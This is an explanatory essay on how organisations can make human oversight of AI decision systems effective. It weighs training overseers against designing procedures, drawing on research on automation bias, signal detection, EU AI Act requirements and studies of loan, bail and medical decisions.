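# Designing AI oversight for people who will never understand the system

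## What human oversight is and two ways to strengthen it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people monitoring an AI system and stepping in when its output is wrong or harmful. Lawmakers and companies rely on it when software helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. In a typical case, a loan officer at a bank receives a score for each application that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and a recommendation to lend or refuse. She has three minutes to follow the recommendation or override it, so she handles 140 applications in a seven-hour day. She knows lending well, but she doesn't know how the system arrives at its score, and nobody at her branch could explain it to her. If the score is wrong, the bank and the applicant both count on her to notice.

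Other people can also correct the system, and for design purposes it helps to count them all as overseers. The loan officer is a professional user, someone whose work the system supports. A reviewer at head office rereads a sample of refusals each week. An outside auditor later examines the records of thousands of decisions and may find that applicants from one district fare worse than their incomes would predict, a pattern no one could see in a single file. The applicant knows only one case, but he knows it better than anyone and can immediately see that the bank has his old salary.

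*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar across computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, defines oversight more narrowly, as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign people to and train them for. This excludes the applicant, which is a loss because he often holds the one fact that would expose the error. But the narrow definition also guards against abuse, since a bank that counts its applicants as overseers may feel free to leave the checking to them.

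Gaube and colleagues sort the assigned overseers by what they watch. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs, like a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic overseers look at many cases together, like a developer who sees accuracy slipping over months and retrains the model. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. All three succeed if they make harm less likely or less severe, but how much this demands varies. The least demanding version is handover, where a person takes over once the system has failed. In error detection, the person identifies wrong outputs and overrides them, which is the loan officer's job. In synergy, the person and system together outperform either alone, which is what a bank promises when it advertises the best of both.

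The timing of oversight also matters. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) distinguishes first-degree overseers, who have counterfactual influence, meaning that the initial decision could have come out differently because of them, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct or reverse a decision already made. The loan officer who sees the score and then decides is a first-degree overseer. If the bank automates its refusals and moves her to the complaints desk, she becomes a second-degree overseer, like auditors and appeal boards, though her knowledge is the same. Laux leaves to case-by-case judgement how to classify the developer who sets the cut-off score for refusal, and so shapes every decision without ever seeing an applicant.

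According to Laux, overseers of either degree can fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. The officer may be tired or short of time. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to go easy on the client, and a course in statistics will not remove that incentive.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the aim of reducing risk and arrive at four conditions, each necessary for a person to oversee well. The table applies these conditions to the loan officer. Its last two columns are drawn from the factors that the paper lists as helping or hindering overseers.

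| Condition | What it means for the loan officer | What training can add | What the bank has to arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome ("causal power") | Her override takes effect | Practice with the override procedure | Authority, a working override, time to use it |
| Knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access") | She can tell that a case is going wrong and what would help | Subject knowledge, practice on past errors | Sight of the application file as well as the score |
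| Self-control | She can keep her attention on the task and act on her decision | Noticing when her attention slips | Work that is neither dull nor exhausting |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent wrong decisions | Knowing what the role demands | Targets that do not pull against the checking |

Training is the only factor on their list that can help with all four conditions. This claim is conceptual, since Sterz and colleagues ran no trial, and they write that parts of the mapping still need considerable empirical research. Their examples suggest that training helps most with knowledge and least with power. A course can teach the officer how to override a score, but if head office routinely reverses her overrides, she has only what they call a pseudo-option. The effect of a rule on her intentions is also hard to predict. A duty to file a report on every override might make her more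 careful, or it might lead her to let a doubtful score stand because she cannot put her doubt into words. The 2025 study *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* holds that satisfying work may encourage the right intentions, but that designers may be unable to stop a person with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, as Sterz and colleagues define it. A bank that blames the officer for a case she had no time to examine is therefore blaming someone who was not responsible for it. Overseers also seem to connect power with knowledge. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) compared participants who had a meaningful choice with participants who had none. Those without a choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured these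 feelings rather than skill, but it gives employers who want alert overseers some reason to offer them real options before sending them on a course.

Sterz and colleagues require the overseer to have sufficient knowledge of her *decision situation*, but she can be unsure or even ignorant about parts of it as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk. Someone who sees that the salary on file is out of date, and knows where to send the correction, meets that standard for that error even if he knows nothing about the model.

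### Three kinds of understanding

People who want overseers to "understand the system" may mean any of three things. The first is knowledge of the subject matter. The officer knows from years of lending which debts are dangerous and what a seasonal income looks like. The second is AI literacy, which is general knowledge of what AI systems can do, where they fail and how to check their output. It includes knowing, for example, that a model tends to do worse on kinds of people who were rare in its training data. The third is knowledge of this system's particular failures. The officer would have this if she knew, say, that since the March update the score has run too low for anyone who changed jobs in the past year.

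Only knowledge of that last sort would let her pick the suspicious scores out of a day's 140 just by looking at them. AI literacy would let her know that some of them are probably wrong. With subject knowledge, she can judge an application afresh and compare her answer with the score, but that takes time, and the bank bought the system to save time. The right mix of knowledge also varies with the role. In Laux's hospital example, the doctor who uses the system needs medical knowledge and some skill in working with the system, while its auditor may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education.

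The officer may never learn how the system fails. Many current systems are opaque, and even their developers cannot readily explain why one applicant scored 41 and another 55. She can learn from experience only if she sees how her decisions turn out. Defaults happen a year or two after the decision, when someone else will probably handle them, and she never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. She also handles 140 cases a day and will not remember most of them. If she does find a pattern in the failures, her employer may lose that knowledge when she leaves for another job.

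The system also changes. Gaube and colleagues list drift, the change in a model's effectiveness over time, among the main difficulties of overseeing AI. They also list shorter cycles from development to release and systems that act on their own over several steps. Laux adds that developers may retrain a system while it is in use. An officer who has learned how the system used to fail may therefore look for errors it no longer makes.

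The most fundamental reason is that overseers may lack the necessary ability. Organisations usually adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Green (2022) builds on her point in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, arguing that judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one. Oversight can still help, because a system that beats an officer on average can make errors that she would catch at once, using information it lacks. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But the difficulty of judging predictions is a reason to doubt any plan that relies on overseers catching up with the system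 by studying it.

### What policies assume: Green's survey

Most policies take for granted that overseers can do the job. Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents from around the world that mandate or give guidance on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were passed or proposed laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the United States, one for criminal justice and one for child welfare. He sorted them by the central principle of each:

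- Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes "solely" on its own. The model is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.
- Fourteen stress human discretion, typically by pointing out that a judge or caseworker may always depart from the score.
- Seven require "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that the person must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without leaning on it.

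Green first finds that the evidence does not support these policies. A rule against solely automated decisions stops applying as soon as someone rubber-stamps the output. Giving people discretion works little better, because they tend to follow wrong advice and override correct advice. In one study he cites, London police judged three times as many of a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. The requirements for meaningful input either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to meet.

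His second finding is that the policies do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and by shifting blame for its errors to the people who operate it. After police in Detroit arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief, who admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators. A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling shows a logical problem with such policies. The court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing so long as the score did not determine the sentence, and it upheld the sentence before it because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green observes that a score has no reason to exist if it is not allowed to change any decision.

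Green's evidence and his definition of oversight limit how far one should trust his verdict. He found his documents through searches, academic literature and news stories, so his proportions describe the documents he collected, not the world's laws. Much of the evidence he cites comes from experiments with lay people. Laux notes that the evidence on such biases is still in dispute, and Sterz and colleagues call the research on oversight as a whole mixed. Green also defines human oversight as judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a specific prediction, which is mostly first-degree oversight in Laux's terms. He does criticise after-the-fact review, arguing that it is slow, that the affected person has to ask for it, and that the human reviewer will judge no better, but he has far less evidence for this. His survey therefore makes a strong case against assuming that the loan officer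 will catch the errors, but a weaker one against auditors and appeals.

Green proposes replacing that assumption with institutional oversight, in two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must justify it in a written report. The report has to show that the use crosses no red line, that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. It must also show, through experiments with lay people and then with practitioners, that people can oversee this algorithm, and include a plan for monitoring the people who oversee it once it is in use. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts already reviews surveillance technology this way, with a city council vote. Under Green's proposal, oversight is presumed ineffective until the agency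 shows otherwise. Laux largely agrees but warns that a written justification can create "illusions of normative certainty", because people disagree about what a fair decision is, whereas deaths and injuries provide a clear benchmark.

### Training the overseer or designing for the one who will not understand

If an organisation goes ahead with a system, it can strengthen oversight in two ways. The training strategy teaches overseers enough to judge the system's output themselves. The bank would have its officers study old cases in which the score was wrong and teach them to recognise the signs of an error. The design strategy arranges procedures and information so that overseers who do not understand the system can still get errors corrected. The bank might send each refused applicant the main facts behind the decision in a fixed format, with a simple way to dispute them. It might also have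 a second officer judge a share of the files without seeing the score.

The best argument for training is that a knowledgeable officer can notice errors that the designers of a procedure didn't foresee, and can stop them before the refusal goes out. An appeal comes after the harm, and only if the applicant suspects an error and has the means to pursue it. A competent first-degree overseer would therefore be most valuable for uncontested errors, meaning wrong decisions that nobody challenges.

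The case for design is that overseers will probably never learn how the system fails, so oversight should draw on knowledge people already have. The applicant, for example, knows his salary, and the second officer knows lending and has not seen the number that might sway her. Laux links this approach to the idea of institutionalised distrust in democratic theory: any office-holder will sometimes fail, so institutions should be built so that one failure does not decide the outcome. This is partly why courts seat twelve jurors instead of one. Such arrangements also stay in place when staff leave. Laux concedes that they have drawbacks. If a regulator rotates auditors to keep them independent of the companies they inspect, each new auditor has to learn the work from scratch.

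The two strategies are compatible, and most sensible schemes will use some of each, but they compete for the same staff hours. The choice between them should depend mostly on measured results. For training, the relevant measures are the detection rate (the share of the system's wrong outputs that an overseer identifies as wrong) and the number of false overrides (correct outputs that she rejects). A course that raises both may leave the bank's decisions no better than before. For design, the relevant measures are how many errors the procedures reveal and how many go uncontested.

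### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains elements of both strategies. Its main duties fall on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Scoring individuals' creditworthiness is one of those uses, so the loan officer's system would normally count as high-risk.

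Article 14 requires providers to build and deliver such systems so that the overseer can understand their relevant capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output when other available information should have led to its rejection. These requirements match the four conditions fairly well, apart from fitting intentions, for which Sterz and colleagues find little direct equivalent. They also point out that the list omits the system's input. An officer could interpret the score perfectly and still miss that someone had left a digit out of the applicant's income. The article also requires two competent people to each verify a remote biometric identification before a deployer acts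 on it, although lawmakers may exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). Deployers must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's part in the decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). It does not give them the power to have the decision changed.

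How much competence an overseer needs is still an open question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is still a challenge to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and weakened its general training duty. Article 4 had obliged all providers and deployers to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" (Official Journal text, EUR-Lex). The reasons, given in Recital 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), were that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

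The same amendment kept the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86 but postponed the first two. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These duties don't cover a system already in service before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs its scoring system before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design could therefore remain exempt from Articles 14 and 26 for years.

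It is uncertain whether a refused applicant can already invoke Article 86. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), written before the amendment, gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right applies only if the system is high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Of the four articles, only the softened Article 4 clearly binds the loan officer's bank in December 2026, and the bank can comply with it without ever checking whether its officers catch a wrong score.

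## Which errors can an overseer notice?

Before choosing between training and design, an organisation can list the errors its system is likely to make and identify who holds the information that would reveal each one. According to Gaube and colleagues, to notice an error, an overseer needs access to a cue that the output is wrong, and must spot that cue and interpret it correctly. Training can help overseers spot and interpret cues, but it can't give them information that is missing from the file, such as a pay slip.

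### Who holds the evidence

Some errors are visible in the file. For example, an officer who compares the typed income with the attached pay slip will notice a missing digit.

What such checking can catch depends on what the files contain. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this checking for food benefits in the United States, using auditors' records of the cause of each payment error. In the simulation, AI software reads every case file and flags possible errors for a human reviewer. It can detect typing slips, arithmetic mistakes and misapplied policy, but not income that the applicant never reported. This brought 19 of the 27 jurisdictions with error rates of 6% or more below that level. All 27 fell below it when the simulated software could also detect what applicants had left out. These results rest on assumptions about which types of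 error software can detect, and no software read real files. In the simulation for Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of flags while the error rate was still above 6%, so more time spent on flags would not have lowered it.

Other errors are known only to the person affected. A borrower knows that she made the March payment her lender failed to record, or that the bank has her old address. In bail decisions, the missing fact is often why a defendant failed to appear in court. Many US courts use risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) says these tools typically count any past failure to appear, whatever the reason. Yet a report from NAPSA, the US association of pretrial services agencies, points out that missed court dates are often unintentional or unavoidable. A defendant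 can explain that he missed a hearing because he was in hospital, which the judge can't work out from the score.

A right to dispute an assessment only helps if the person who knows of an error wants it corrected. ABC7 News reported that in San Francisco in 2017, a defendant answered "no" to a question about earlier time served on a nine-question risk assessment, although he had served three months in San Mateo County. The judge assumed the assessment was accurate and released him. Five days later a man was shot and killed, and the defendant became one of two suspects. Only the defendant had known of the error, and he had no reason to dispute it because he benefited from it.

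A check against San Mateo's records would have exposed the wrong answer, so this is an error that another system or specialist could notice. The same can happen in content moderation. Suppose a platform's software flags a post in Amharic as a threat, and the moderator sees only a machine translation. A native speaker might recognise the threat as a line from a popular song, but the moderator couldn't tell that from the translation. Adding a second checker can greatly reduce the number of missed errors. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example in which a person catches 80% of hazards and an AI system catches 60%, so together they miss only 8% (0.2 × 0.4). That figure assumes that the two fail independently, and it would be higher if they tended to miss the same hazards.

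Finally, some errors are invisible in a single case when the decision is made. A bank learns that it lent to the wrong person only when he defaults. Drift and bias may show only in statistics over many cases. According to the Harvard Gazette's *How social change brings bias to predictive models used in criminal justice*, models trained on people born in the 1980s substantially overpredicted arrests among people born in the 1990s, who grew up as crime was falling. The score would still look plausible to a judge deciding one young defendant's case.

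People using an AI system can miss even a severe decline in its accuracy. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings with an AI system's help. The researchers cut the system's accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants reported noticing the decline, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system. Participants overrode some of the wrong advice, so they were better at doubting single outputs than at seeing the trend. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect such failures because they can track results across many patients.

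Overseers who watch the statistics need enough cases to notice errors. When the San Francisco sheriff's office checked the accuracy of 22 pretrial risk assessments, the local court objected that there had been 8,134 in 2025 and that a usual sample would be 300 to 400 (San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026)). The objection is sound because, if 2% of assessments contain a mistake, a random sample of 22 has a 64% chance of containing no mistakes.

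Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that for bias, someone also has to decide what counts as unfair. For example, the developer of a hiring system might set minimum selection rates for minority groups. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the question of whether the employer's overseer would then be bound by the developer's idea of fairness.

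### Oversight as signal detection

Even with the evidence, a reviewer has to decide how much suspicion justifies an override. Langer and colleagues propose analysing this decision with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements based on imperfect evidence. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from her threshold (how much evidence she needs before she overrides). If she lowers her threshold, she catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs. To catch more errors without more false overrides, she needs greater sensitivity, which may come from skill or better information.

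*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the detection rate, *F* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who overrides at random has equal *H* and *F* and scores zero. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs scores about 1.9.

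Suppose an overseer reviews 100,000 decisions, of which 2% are wrong. She catches 1,200 of the 2,000 errors but also overrides 4,900 of the 98,000 right outputs, so only about one in five of her overrides is justified. Although she leaves 95% of right outputs alone, they outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, so her overrides introduce more mistakes than they correct.

Her review leaves 5,700 wrong decisions, made up of 800 errors she missed and 4,900 she introduced, whereas the system alone would have made 2,000. Her review therefore helps overall only if the average system error is more than four times as harmful as the average false override. This may be true on a platform where the errors are credible death threats left online and the false overrides are deleted jokes. An organisation that relies on such a reviewer should be able to explain why this is true of its own decisions.

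The reviewer could demand more evidence before overriding. The best threshold, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, is the ratio of right to wrong outputs multiplied by the ratio of what is at stake in each. If the stakes are equal, she should override only when what she sees is at least 49 times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right. If the evidence is normally distributed, as the theory usually assumes, she would then make only about 130 false overrides, and two-thirds of her overrides would be justified. But she would catch only about 270 of the 2,000 errors. An auditor who looked only at the share of justified overrides would think she had improved enormously.

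Overall accuracy can also hide a change in threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that interface design can cause such a change, even for experts.

Reviewing 100,000 cases at three minutes each takes 5,000 hours, or more than four hours for each error caught. Three minutes may be optimistic. In one state's benefit reviews, which Chohlas-Wood used as a benchmark, experienced caseworkers needed just under five minutes to check income alone and about seven and a half for a broader check. At the slower rate, the 100,000 cases would take 12,500 hours. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants who had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

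### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

A more accurate system can leave the reviewer with just as much reading and a smaller share of justified overrides. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and she performs exactly as before, she catches 300 errors and makes 4,975 false overrides, so only about one override in 18 is justified. The reading still takes 5,000 hours. Better systems may also attract more use. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a review agency's error rate halves while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

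An overseer will probably get worse at noticing errors when they become rare. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cited vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated operator monitoring an automated industrial plant can't keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms therefore have to watch for unlikely faults, though someone must then notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

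Rarity affects people who are actively searching, such as a loan officer who has to decide on each file, as well as operators watching a dial. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases in that work showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed only 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, so the evidence had been visible. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity was not the only difference between the settings. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the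 clinic, where the patients seemed real.

People probably miss more targets when targets are rare because their threshold for reporting one rises. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change consistently. Professionals were not significantly less affected than novices. If the same is true of AI oversight, teaching reviewers what errors look like won't be enough, because they may recognise the signs and still accept the output.

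The size of the effect is less certain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias. The shift was also larger when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, which loan officers rarely find out. The mammography numbers also come from reading images, not loan files, so they shouldn't be applied to banks.

Trust in the system adds to the problem. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images in which a simulated model had marked possible targets. The more accurate the model was, the more often they accepted its false alarms. Overseers may also be no more likely to correct large errors than smaller ones. In an experiment in *Putting a human in the loop*, people who monitored an algorithm's estimates adjusted 60% of those with large errors and 64% of those with smaller ones.

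An organisation can't tell how much its overseers miss by watching how busy they are or asking how confident they feel. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code ran tests and inspected outputs without producing the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they detected few defects as on tasks where they detected many. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends a more direct measure, which is to plant known errors and count how many the overseers catch, much as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. This measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and overseers can catch only those for which they have the evidence.

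The table matches each kind of error to the measures that could address it. One measure is structured disclosure, which is information in a fixed format that people can use without technical knowledge.

| Where the evidence is | Example | Measures that could reach the error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the file | Income typed with a digit missing | Trained reviewers who see the whole file; software that flags inconsistent entries | Reviewers miss rare errors, and reading takes time |
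| With the affected person | A payment the lender never recorded; a good reason for a missed hearing | Structured disclosure of the facts used, with an easy way to dispute them | Some people won't respond, and few will report errors in their favour |
| With another system or specialist | A jail term in another county's records; a song lyric mistaken for a threat | Checks against outside records; a second opinion | Correlated errors |
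| In later outcomes | A borrower with a high score who defaults | Tracking results and comparing them with the predictions | Results arrive late, and never for refused applicants |
| In statistics over many cases | Falling accuracy; worse results for one group | Continuous monitoring; outside audits with large enough samples | Requires an agreed standard of fairness, and may come too late for people already harmed |

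## Training the people who oversee

Overseers could in principle learn to catch errors that are visible in the file, such as a missing digit in someone's income. The broadest way to teach them is a course in AI literacy. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes that such courses address specific misconceptions, since many users don't realise that a chatbot's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. It also recommends plain summaries of how well a system is likely to perform, because a benchmark score of 85% means little to most people.

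An employer can also teach the known failures of its own system. A bank might tell its loan officers that the system scores people too low when they have just changed jobs. Another method is to have staff practise on cases the system got wrong, then tell them which errors they missed. Many programmes combine several of these methods. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that began with a lecture on what AI can and can't do and continued with practice on a chatbot. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) uses a debugging exercise to help lay users judge when to rely on a system.

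### The best case for training

People who know a subject well resist wrong advice better than beginners do. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

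Other studies found a similar pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points for all readers combined. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. The tool's wrong answers influenced people with more clinical training much less, but still influenced them to some extent.

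Very experienced radiologists acquired their resistance to wrong AI suggestions over years of medical practice, and no course in AI can substitute for that. People who stay in a profession for decades may also differ from beginners in other ways. Even these radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These findings give employers a better reason to keep skilled staff than to buy a course.

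### Twenty hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write requests to them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

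The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional references. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see unmodified recommendations and the other 22 to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the reasoning. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), they gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

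Physicians who saw the unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the first-choice diagnosis was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss there was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which suggests an even larger loss among those who did.

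The trial therefore shows that 20 hours of training did not protect physicians from wrong advice, but it can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (60 physicians) and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (72 physicians) also enrolled only people with AI training. The second tested prompts added at the moment of decision. Qazi and colleagues did not include a group without AI, so one can't tell whether flawed advice was worse than none.

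One could also object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so physicians might have made the same mistakes if a colleague or a textbook had supplied the false findings. To separate automation bias from ordinary misinformation, the trial would have needed a third group who saw the same errors attributed to a human. The practical danger remains either way, since physicians who followed the flawed advice still reasoned worse. But if the objection is right, physicians need practice in checking any claim against the case in front of them, rather than a course on the peculiarities of language models.

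### Trained people compared with untrained people

Other researchers have made the comparison that the Qazi trial lacks, though mostly with laypeople and short lessons. Such lessons can raise AI literacy, at least as measured by questionnaires. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 American adults did an exercise where they played a language model in training, and 133 did a control activity. The first group then reported higher AI literacy (55.2 points versus 51.4, a difference of just under 0.6 standard deviations). Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, possibly because both activities covered the limits of AI. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), scores on one topic rose from 69% to 81% after interactive lessons. A basic control group's scores on the same topic rose from 63% to 71%, so much of the gain may have come from taking the test twice.

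*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) reports that trainees on a robotics programme improved on the quizzes after each unit, but not significantly on general tests of AI literacy. The groups were small, with 13 trainees in the first, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. An employer who judges a course by its closing quiz would satisfy the softened AI literacy duty in EU law, but may be measuring little more than whether people remember the course.

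People who know about AI can still miss its errors. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants followed wrong recommendations from a machine-learning model even though they could usually do the task alone, had information showing that the model's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to understand it. They still rejected wrong recommendations more often than right ones. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied machine-learning lessons for lay users, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites it for the point that AI literacy shapes how people rely on AI. A change in reliance is not necessarily an improvement, since people may also override correct recommendations more often.

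The simplest training is a one-sentence warning that the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) tested this on people who sorted images of cells by colour with help from a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one type of image. People who had been warned misclassified 32% of the images of that type, compared with 35% for people who hadn't been warned and only 4% for a group that worked without AI. The warning apparently had more effect after the AI was removed. Warned participants then misclassified 15% of these images, compared with 24% for the unwarned, so fewer of the warned participants had adopted the AI's mistake as their own rule. This later effect is useful in a school, but an overseer has to catch the error while the system is running.

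### Practice on the system's failures

Seeing a system fail has a much larger effect than hearing that it might. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, identified it and proposed a repair. The students first spent a session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, the researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it, then had them practise with it. Half of the students used an aid that made no mistakes. The other half used one that raised no alarm for two faults out of ten, and the researchers told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected faults, to make sure they noticed the failures.

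In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to notice in time. The gap narrowed because experiencing one failure was enough for most of the students who had only been warned to catch up, not because the training had worn off.

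The training helped students only with the kind of failure they had practised. For the last fault, the aid correctly raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of all students carried out the wrong repair. Those who had practised on missed alarms did no better than the rest. A fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, practice with false diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them more watchful while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the system performs.

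These percentages are rough, since only 23 students completed the experiment. They practiced and were tested on the same day, so the results don't show whether the effect would last a few days or through a year of routine work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review by Raja Parasuraman and the same laboratory's Dietrich Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. That is compatible with the spacecraft result, because a measure can reduce a bias without preventing it. But it does mean that a trained overseer can't be treated as a reliable safeguard.

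### Experience on the job

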